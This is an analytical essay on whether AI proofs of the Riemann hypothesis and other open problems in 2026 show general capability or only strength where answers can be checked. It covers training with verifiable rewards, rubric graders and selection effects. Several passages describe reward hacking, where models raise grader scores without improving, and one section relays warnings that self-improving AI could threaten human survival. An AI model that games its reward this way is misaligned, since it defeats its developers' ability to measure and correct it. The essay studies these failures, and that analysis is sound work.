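The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest, because an ability can be useful in a field without being what limits progress there. A biologist needs coherent arguments but may spend most of a year waiting for experiments. OpenAI was fairly careful about this, calling the abilities "useful" and saying that people would still choose the problems and interpret the results. Its argument is a good reason to expect some improvement in other sciences, but estimating how much would require tests of those other skills.

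### Yudkowsky's warning-sign argument

Developers choose which results to publish, and the famous problems that fell first may have been the ones that happened to suit AI. Yudkowsky thinks this was a reasonable suspicion until November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his statement on the proof, which amounts to this:

1. Over the past three decades, people named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI more often than any other mathematical problem.
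2. They named it before anyone knew what AI would be good at, so nobody can have picked it because it suited AI.
3. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".
4. Improvements to AI are among the things people can test.
5. So AI may soon become very good at improving AI, and that could threaten human survival.

Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Uranium at 15% is not immediately deadly, but most of the separation work is already done, and the same equipment can go on enriching it. Yudkowsky likewise fears the production process and what it may produce next. The comparison obscures the disputed step, because enriching uranium from 15%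 to 90% takes more of the same process, while going from proofs to AI research means changing the task. His third premise asserts that the same methods will work on the new task.

The Riemann hypothesis was named in advance, though the record is thinner than "three decades" suggests. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a coffee break at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, when the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. If that happened, he added, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky named the problem as a dangerous threshold.

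Other supposed examples are less clear. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Williams describes it, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The proof is the AI's assignment rather than a warning sign. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström reports that he remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another example, but when he looked it up, Alexander's example was P versus NP.

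That slip points to a remaining problem with selection. There were several famous candidates, and if P versus NP had been solved first, people would now be quoting Alexander. Still, the Riemann hypothesis was at or near the top of everyone's list, and a developer that reports failing on a problem and later solves it has not simply picked an easy one. Before the proof, Anthropic described how a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Sutherland told Scientific American that this was further evidence that AI could do interesting research and not just solve the specific problems people gave it.

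Naming a target in advance helps make it a valid test, but it is not enough. Researchers who announce before a drug trial that they will measure blood pressure can't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards, but they could still find that the drug lowers blood pressure without preventing heart attacks. Similarly, the early naming of the Riemann hypothesis prevents people from switching to a more flattering target later, but it does not establish that a machine able to prove the hypothesis must be dangerous or broadly capable.

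People believed that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis must show general progress because the problem looked impossible by any known route. James Maynard, who with Larry Guth had made the biggest advance on it in decades, told Scientific American that he had no good idea how to start and that any solution would take a lot of new mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. But a machine may not need broad abilities to do something people find hard. Yates himself compares the proof to "Move 37", a celebrated 2016 move by AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go.

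Perhaps the problem was easier than everyone had thought. Häggström reports that Nate Soares conceded this but found it worrying, because if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, radically more efficient AI algorithms might be easier to find than expected too. This is a good answer to anyone who takes comfort in the problem's easiness, but it is weaker as evidence about AI research, because the hypothesis might have been easy for reasons peculiar to mathematics, such as the many proven theorems that a model can combine.

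"Anything you can definitely test" covers more than mathematics. It also includes whether software passes its tests, whether an attack on a network gets in, and whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing. Häggström notes that software engineering and cybersecurity are the other two fields in which AI has advanced tremendously over the past year, and he thinks that both, like mathematics, have much in common with AI research. This pattern fits well with both Yudkowsky's premise and the rival view that AI has become skilled only where a computer can check the answer, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

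Many important questions are harder to check than a proof. A computer can verify a proof quickly, but a drug trial takes years, and economists may argue for decades about whether a policy worked. AI research is somewhere in between. Small experiments are quick, but the most informative test of a new method is often to train a full-size model with it, which is slow and very expensive. Some questions may have no definite test, such as whether an AI will remain safe once it is more capable than the people testing it. A commenter on Snider's post worried that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would greatly speed up AI research while lasting progress on safety remained far away.

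Yudkowsky could be right about the danger even if the proof is no evidence of general capability, because his conclusion requires only that AI become very good at AI research, which is one kind of task. Snider agrees that leaps in mathematics will soon lead to leaps in AI research, but is less alarmed because superhuman research ability arrived before "broad real-world autonomy". This account may or may not be reassuring about safety, but it describes uneven progress, even though Snider takes the proof very seriously.

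### Aaronson's consistency argument

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published a week after the Navier–Stokes result, Aaronson (2026) addresses former sceptics, including himself. He recalls that in about 2006, he and many other computer scientists would have said it was wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They would have expected AI agents to break out of containment and hack websites first, and then AIs to solve major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize Problems, at which point it would be time to panic. Both had happened by September 2026. Aaronson argues that people who say in advance what would change their minds ought to change them when it happens, so the sceptics of 2006 should now accept that the upheaval they dismissed has begun.

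As a test of honesty, Aaronson suggests imagining that you sent the news of those few weeks back twenty years and asked your younger self whether it looked like the start of a singularity, a runaway transformation of the world by AI. He answers "yes, absolutely", and adds that the answer can't be taken back.

The argument works only against people who thought that solving a Millennium problem would be decisive, and Aaronson reconstructs that position from memory without quoting anyone. His conclusion is also more limited than his tone suggests. He says that the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still has to unload the dishwasher. This is compatible with AI having transformed mathematics but barely changed many other kinds of work.

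The former sceptics' best defence is that they chose a bad test. In 2006 it was natural to assume that a machine able to solve a Millennium problem could also do nearly everything else. They have since learned that developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is a reason to think such a proof more likely under narrow progress than it seemed in 2006, which makes it weaker evidence of general progress. People who discover that a test is faulty should stop relying on it, even if they once promised to accept its result, but they need evidence of the fault beyond their dislike of the result.

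Aaronson can reply that the sceptics also named agents that escape and hack, not just mathematics, and that it would be a coincidence if all their tests had been bad. This supports his view, but it would support it more if the signs had less in common. A model can practise both hacking and proving theorems with a clear signal of success. If the sceptics of 2006 had asked for an AI that could run a school well, and one now did, they would find that much harder to dismiss.

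### The charge of moving goalposts

Aaronson is angriest at people who keep revising the test. He describes a "shell game" in which they respond to each new success by saying that of course AI could do that, then promise to reconsider when it does something else, but never do. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt explains how careful people can fall into this habit. The best way to judge a problem's difficulty is often to look at the structure of its proof afterwards, but a finished proof can make the problem look easy. Anyone who lowers their estimate of a problem's difficulty each time a model solves it will never count any success as evidence of general progress.

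In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts that less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him AI was incapable of real creativity because no AI had ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answers that AI could hardly have met this standard yet, since an open problem takes years to acquire that kind of prestige and the best models have been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

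In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, and they say the AI proofs do not meet this definition. They have a fair point about what mathematicians want from a proof, and this wish for understanding came before the AI proof. Maynard had already told Scientific American that he would be thrilled to have a proof from "an alien or God or AI", provided he could understand it. But the objection fails as an argument about the model's ability, because a computer has checked every step of the proof and redefining the word does not make producing the proof any easier.

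Former sceptics who say that they chose the wrong test in 2006 can show good faith by naming a better one before any AI has passed it. The obvious choice, P versus NP, which Aaronson calls the "Final Boss" of mathematics, would repeat the original mistake. AI has also already settled VP versus VNP, which mathematicians had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. A sceptic who thinks mathematics was the wrong subject for a test should name a task outside it, preferably one where no computer can check the answer.

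## The view that they show strength only where answers can be checked

Four days after the Riemann proof, Williams described two opposite ways to interpret it and did not choose between them. The proof could mean that AI is close to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky has warned about. Or the kind of intelligence it required might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which case we could end up with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

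The way developers train their models makes the second possibility more plausible than it would be for people, who can usually manage a guest list if they can do research mathematics. One of the developers' most successful ways of improving a model's reasoning needs an automatic check on each answer, and few subjects have automatic checks as good as those in mathematics. If this method drove the progress, we should expect models to become superb at mathematics whether or not they improve much at anything else. A famous proof would then be weak evidence about work that no computer can mark. In the invented example of likelihood ratios, this consideration cut the ratio from 3 to 1.2.

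Newport made a similar argument in May, in the email that Marcus printed. He compared OpenAI to the drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight, because its most impressive results come from mathematics and coding, two of the few areas that suit language models. Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how general the unit distance result was, "either within mathematics or outside", and that there were no data on how the model did on other benchmarks. Marcus's complaint has lost some force now that the public can use models closely related to those behind later results, but Newport's argument doesn't depend on secrecy. A mathematician who commented on the post pointed out that pure mathematics is a perfect subject for advertising, because most people think it takes enormous intelligence and results in some fields are easy to verify.

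### How training with a checker works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had learned only from large amounts of text, and trained it on questions in mathematics, coding and logic to produce a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the training worked like this:

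1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with its working followed by a final answer.
2. A simple program checks each attempt. For a mathematical problem, it compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code on prepared tests. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software works out how far each score is from the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out they are).
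4. It adjusts the model to make the attempts with above-average scores more likely in future and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

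The model gets no worked solutions to imitate, and the check looks only at its final answer, so whatever habits lead to correct answers become more common. In R1-Zero, these habits included writing much longer working, going back over earlier steps and trying alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

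The training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts, so the check has to be quick. An expert who spent one minute marking each attempt would need more than forty years of full-time work.

The check also has to be reliable. Suppose all 16 attempts are wrong, but the checker passes one by mistake. Because that attempt stands out from the rest, it gets a value of nearly +4, more than twice what a correct attempt got in the earlier example. Training then pushes the model hard towards whatever produced the mistaken pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at the task. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the grader for reasoning tasks because it had found that such graders are vulnerable to reward hacking during long training runs.

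Comparing final answers is also an imperfect check, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Lean avoids this problem for proofs by checking every step. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, which, together with a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks a school exercise, so its checks remain as trustworthy when the problems get harder.

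If checkability is what matters, AI should do well on checkable problems however hard they are, and worse on uncheckable ones even if people find them easy. This helps to explain why people who expected AI to stop at a certain level of difficulty have predicted its progress poorly. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes proof, for example, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining Millennium Prize Problems as being as far out of reach for AI as for humans.

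Applying this explanation to the 2026 results is still an inference, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full accounts of how they trained the models. Some evidence also counts against the strictest version of the explanation. When Alex Wei announced OpenAI's Olympiad result in July 2025, he wrote that proofs several pages long are hard to verify and that the company had needed to go beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. If so, OpenAI already had a training method that could work with less exact checks. But a proof is still either right or wrong, and experts who read it carefully usually agree on which, so judging proofs is close to exact checking.

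### Tasks without a checker

A computer can check parts of a wedding plan, such as whether the costs add up and whether the photographer is free on the day. But nobody finds out whether the guests enjoyed themselves until the wedding is over, and the couple can't hold it 16 times with different plans and compare the results.

Some tasks are hard to check for other reasons. Readers can react to a short story within minutes, but they disagree about what is good. A manager may learn within a year how well a new hire does, but never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, including creative writing, advice and explanations. They add that the gap between models' performance on open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as developers have scaled up training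 with exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the standard method fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

Even mathematics includes work that no program can check, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem* quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that machines are "abysmal" at this and that their questions are all boring, obviously true or obviously false. After OpenAI's August results, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown's admission that "We still haven't solved math" and that Astra wasn't building new branches of the subject. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) calls the September and October results an achievement without qualification, but notes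 that humans gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them.

These remarks fit the view well, but they are weaker evidence than they look because it can take years for people to recognize a good question, as Häggström pointed out about the Riemann hypothesis. And Buzzard spoke in July, before most of the relevant results.

The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence of how clearly the model could have written if someone had insisted, because Alpöge said he made the proof long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he released only the Lean code and no readable paper. He first said the unpublished paper was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was 60,000. He also said that he finds big numbers funny and that most of the proof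 was probably unnecessary. Training could also explain some of the length, since Lean accepts a bloated proof as readily as an elegant one, and a model that earns its reward by passing a checker has no reason to write briefly or clearly.

### Training with graders instead

The main reply to this view is that developers don't need an exact check. They can use a second language model to grade the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

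Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a strong language model looked at a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, each with a weight for its importance. A criterion for a question about chest pain might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A grader then decided which criteria each attempt met. In the simplest version, the reward was

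reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

An exact check is equivalent to a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer is correct. The best results came from training with a grader that used the whole rubric to give a single mark out of ten. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one whose grader gave a mark out of ten without a rubric.

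This shows that training can work without exact answers, but two details limit how much it proves. The rubrics were less useful when the model that wrote them had no reference answer. In one comparison, the HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%. Developers have no such answer to supply for tasks that nobody has yet done well. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, for training and evaluation, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, rather than better answers. However, the model also improved on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% over the same baseline, which suggests that this doesn't explain all of the gain.

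Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later examined this worry directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained some models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and others with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate one, then had three still stronger models grade the same answers. On medical questions, among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the course of training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

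Better graders help a great deal and are likely to keep improving as models do, but they can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. When the stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the more accurate grader to the original model on 85.8% of questions. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is easy to list what a good answer should contain but impossible to list every way it might go wrong. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and very little was for avoiding errors or padding.

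Motwani and colleagues got a more encouraging result with short stories. Their method relies on the fact that judging which of two stories is better is often easier than writing the better one. For each prompt, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several stories, and a frozen copy of the same model compared them in pairs. The copy started with one criterion, and the researchers added another every 100 steps, so the model never had long to exploit a fixed list. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training on a full rubric from the start stopped helping after a few hundred steps, but this method still produced gains after 1,000.

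This experiment is the best evidence here against the claim that models can improve only where an exact check exists. People were the final judges, and few kinds of writing are less like a proof than fiction. But the trained model only had to beat its earlier version, and the earlier version of a small model is easy to improve on. Nothing in the experiment is comparable to solving a problem that no human had been able to solve.

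Planning a wedding would be a harder case because the request is vague. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that loosely posed questions lead to vague rubrics, whose rewards teach the model little. It proposes rewriting each question as a specific scenario that a grader can assess. That may well produce better training data, but a large part of planning a real wedding is working out what the couple wants.

In early 2025, DeepSeek trained its models for far longer with exact checks than with learned graders. R1-Zero trained against exact checks for 10,400 steps. Its successor, R1, trained with learned graders on general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Motwani and colleagues have since gone well past 400 steps with a different kind of grader. The evidence therefore supports a milder version of the view, in which developers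 can train models on work that no program can check, but the gains are smaller and harder to sustain.

### What earlier milestones led to

Sceptics also argue from history that people have repeatedly mistaken a machine's success at one impressive task for progress towards general intelligence.

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some reason for confidence, because their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. They also expected that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In another article that year, written with Cliff Shaw, they suggested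 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Computers eventually met both the chess and theorem predictions, almost thirty years late, but without the broad ability Simon and Newell had expected.

The theorem came in October 1996. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. Writing + for "or" and *n* for "not", the third is

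*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

The logician Alfred Tarski had worked on the question and given it to students, but nobody had settled it. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave it to a program called EQP, which derived new equations from old ones for about eight days until it proved that the answer is yes. *The New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". Similar programs later answered other questions that could be stated as a few equations, and engineers used related tools to verify hardware, but most mathematicians continued to work without such programs.

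Seven months later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match that *Newsweek* had billed as "The Brain's Last Stand". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in 1979 that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he had concluded that chess didn't require thought. The machine examined about 200 million positions per second on chips designed for chess. IBM retired it after the match, and its successors became far better at chess but not good at anything else.

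Go seemed like a better test, because it has too many possible moves for a machine to win by Deep Blue's methods. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Many commentators thought that a machine had acquired something like intuition. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining who had won. The trained program could only play Go, but by the end of 2017 DeepMind had used a version of its method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, and AlphaProof later applied the same approach to proofs in Lean. Results in all of these tasks can be checked exactly, so AlphaGo is a closer precedent for the checkability view than Deep Blue.

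Buzzard told Live Science that mathematical AI was where chess programs had been a few decades earlier, and that the interesting moment for chess came when Deep Blue beat the best human. Mathematics had not yet had such a moment when he spoke. It arguably has now, but by this analogy that could matter enormously for mathematics and very little for anything else.

The obvious weakness of the analogy is that Deep Blue, EQP and AlphaGo were each built for one task, whereas most of the 2026 results came from general-purpose models. People can therefore investigate how broadly those models have improved. Mathematics is also far more varied than a board game. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release did not share a single set of rules and a single way to win.

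The list of milestones is also selective, because it leaves out language models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and write simple programs, although it had been trained only to predict the next word of a text. This seemingly narrow training had produced unusually broad abilities. A sceptic can answer that predicting text from across the internet gives a model practice in almost every subject, while training on proofs gives it practice only in mathematics.

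Starting from a general model doesn't guarantee broad improvement, though. R1-Zero started from a general model and was trained against exact checks. It became much better at competition mathematics and also did very well on graduate-level science questions with definite answers, but DeepSeek found that it performed poorly in areas such as writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. The company had to add other kinds of training to fix this. R1-Zero shows that a general-purpose model can make most of its progress in one direction, which the comparison with Deep Blue could not show. It is not a guide to how well current models write, because developers have now had almost two more years to work on the problem.

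## The view that successes mean little without the failures

Marcus's complaint about a numerator without a denominator concerned a single result, but Tao made the same point about the whole field in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, who quote the lecture, add that outsiders seldom learn whether an older or rival model would have done as well on the same problem.

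People who hold this view accept that the proofs are correct. They object to judging a model's capability from successes its developer chose, before the developer has disclosed how many problems the model tried, the prompts and the cost. Without the number of problems tried, nobody can say how often the model succeeds. A prompt can contain part of the solution. For the unit distance problem, an instruction to look for a counterexample would have given away the first of Gowers's hints. The cost shows whether a success took an ordinary run or an enormous one.

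When OpenAI released its ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison found the transparency decent but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. He also wanted to see the prompts. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that it spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. It also shared prompts in which staff reminded the model that they were "not looking for low hanging fruit".

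### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving each open problem it tries, and a developer gives it *n* problems. If the outcomes are independent, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a 0.5% chance of solving each problem will almost certainly fail if it tries only one. If it tries 500, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of solving at least one, and on average it will solve two or three. If the developer announces only the successes, the model will look as if it can solve famous problems on request.

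A model ten times better than this one would solve 5% of the problems it tries and, given 500, would be virtually certain to solve at least one. The news that a model has solved an open problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.92, or about 1.09, in favour of the better model. If outsiders had picked one problem beforehand and the model had solved it, the ratio would have been 5 / 0.5 = 10. Publishing the full count would also help distinguish the two models, because the weaker one would solve two or three of the 500 and the better one about 25.

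Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the effect stronger. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of five problems and no chance of solving the other 495. Its average chance is still 0.5%, but the probability of at least one success rises to 97%. But the outcomes may not be independent. If all 500 problems need an ability that the model lacks, it will fail on all of them.

The same arithmetic explains why medical researchers worry about unpublished drug trials. A company that runs twenty trials of a useless drug and publishes the best one may convince doctors that the drug works. Although choosing one proof from 500 attempts exaggerates how often a model succeeds, the proof is still valid, and the selection can't make a model with no mathematical ability appear to have some. If the chance of solving each problem were one in a million, 500 attempts would produce a success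 only about 0.05% of the time.

Even one success in 500 is strong evidence that a model can sometimes do research-level mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that the model can do so reliably or is far better than its predecessor, which are the claims people usually want to make when a company announces a new model.

### What OpenAI disclosed

eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying in May that it had tested its model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which could mean ten problems or a thousand.

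Noam Brown admitted in August that the model had failed on other major problems, but added that OpenAI had not spent much on each one. The number of attempts that people cite for August is a rumour. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mathstodon, a social network used by mathematicians, quoted a 23 August blog post that reported talk in San Francisco of "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions", which would be a success rate of 2%.

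Reports also differ on what the $2,000 covers. Willison took it to be the cost of each solution, while Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* took it to cover all ten. OpenAI's wording, which thezvi quotes, supports the second reading, since it gives roughly $2,000 as the price of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". That averages about $200 per solution.

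That figure covers finding the solutions but not writing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, which OpenAI describes as later steps. It also uses the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra costs about twice as much. Most importantly, it leaves out the failures. If OpenAI tried 500 problems, as rumoured, and each failure cost as much as a success, it spent about $100,000 for ten solutions, or $10,000 each.

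OpenAI also gave no comparison with other models. Within a day of the announcement, Alpöge had used Claude Fable to solve five of the ten problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Marcus mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. thezvi agreed that OpenAI should have given the older Sol a similar budget, but argued that Fable's success is a reason to think more highly of Fable, not less highly of Astra. Both points are fair. Alpöge's test shows that solving five of these problems did not require Astra, so the August results are poor evidence of a sudden leap between models. But the test gives little evidence of how Fable would do on open problems in general, because these ten were already known to be within another model's reach.

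OpenAI disclosed much more in October, after consulting an independent advisory group of mathematicians. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems and produced results for 372 of them, or 9.3%. Counting only the 63% that Leech and colleagues class as fully solved leaves about 234, or 6% of all those tried. A few withdrawn proofs barely change these rates.

Leech and colleagues count 722 papers in the release, while other accounts give 706. Either total is nearly twice the number of problems. The success rate has to count problems rather than papers, because the 4,000 are problems. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give 18%, about double the true rate.

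Leech and colleagues also point out that 9.3% is far below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say in their summary which problems the 45% covered, so the two figures can't show whether the model did better or worse than before. The same model could solve 45% of a list of problems chosen because they looked promising and 9% of a longer, harder list.

The October costs have the same gap as the August ones. OpenAI stated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot. From this, Leech and colleagues roughly estimated a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failure cost the same, the total spending per full solution was about 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000. Failures may well cost more, because a model that finds a proof can stop early, while one that doesn't may continue until its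 budget runs out. The average may also hide large differences. OpenAI said that the paper on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, perhaps partly to protect its methods. The same ten came with summaries of the model's reasoning. So for most of the results, outsiders know roughly how often the model succeeded but not exactly what OpenAI asked it to do.

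### Problems with secret answers

Researchers can avoid hidden failures by choosing the problems before any model tries them and reporting every outcome. One way is to use problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten such questions in February. Each had come up in the research of one of the eleven authors, who had a proof of about five pages. They posted the encrypted answers online and released the key about a week later. No model could have memorised a published solution, and because every question had a known answer, a failure could not be blamed on an impossible question.

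First Proof does not call itself a benchmark because it has only ten questions and no marking scheme. In its authors' tests, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of the two was almost identical to a proof that turned out to exist already. OpenAI ran its internal model for a week with "expert feedback" from mathematicians and thought that six of its ten answers were probably right.

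The Harvard Mathematics Department later reported that the models had collectively solved at least six problems. Pooling the results brings back some of the selection effect, because a problem counts as solved if any of the many entrants solved it. The organisers also found some answers nearly impossible to check and often couldn't tell how much people had helped.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all four systems themselves on ten new problems in late May and early June. Each system had 24 hours, with no human help after the start, and could use only publicly available models. About thirty specialists marked the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. Before seeing any results, the problems' contributors wrote down how hard they thought each one was. The organisers had also checked that several leading models couldn't solve any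 of the ten within half an hour, so the problems were somewhat harder for AI than a random sample would have been.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed, meaning that its answer needed no more than minor revisions. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that did best, in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it until both accept the proof. It passed on six problems, at about $350 per problem. If we leave out one problem that ProofCouncil missed because of a technical fault, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four of the remaining nine, at about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil spent about $530 for each problem it solved, compared with less than $30 for ChatGPT alone. Someone who heard only about the six successes could not tell how much of the improvement came from spending more.

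The published failures also show that the time a problem takes people doesn't reliably predict whether AI can solve it. None of the systems made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of working on it a third of the time. Yet one system found a new solution to a problem about random processes that had taken three specialists four or five weeks. If the organisers had published only the second result, readers might have concluded that AI could do anything that takes an expert less than a month.

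Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for a system that solves six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%. Independent marking also matters. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch by the study's own criterion. An AI verifier accepted nine answers, and the tenth was only a partial solution, so this score can't be compared with the six that human referees gave ProofCouncil.

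First Proof's third batch, in October, changed the scoring so that an incorrect proof could earn negative marks, while a blank answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this counts the burden of reading wrong proofs as part of a system's performance. Readers can't see that burden when a developer publishes only its successes.

### Fixed lists of open problems

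The other approach is to fix a list of unsolved problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes how Google researchers did this in January with 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's Erdős website. Google's Gemini model attempted the problems, another AI step screened the answers, and human experts judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. The team settled the status of 13 problems. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the model had found the other eight in the literature.

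Eight of the 13 problems weren't open, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for solving open problems. The five new solutions amount to 0.7%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits the system with solving only four by itself, or 0.6%. The 0.5% chance in the calculation above is therefore realistic for an early 2026 model, even on a list with many obscure problems. Finding out whether a solution was already known took more work than checking whether it was correct. Some correct answers were also worthless because the model had misread the question.

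The count can also depend on what qualifies as a problem and as a solution. The 353 Erdős problems in Google DeepMind's May announcement were statements written in Lean, some of which covered parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solved statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board sorted them into four ranks by importance. The lowest rank, "Moderately Interesting", requires that a problem was posed at least ten years ago and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. The highest is for results that most mathematicians in any field would want to hear about. Each problem has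 its own program for checking answers. Epoch runs each model it tests four times on every problem.

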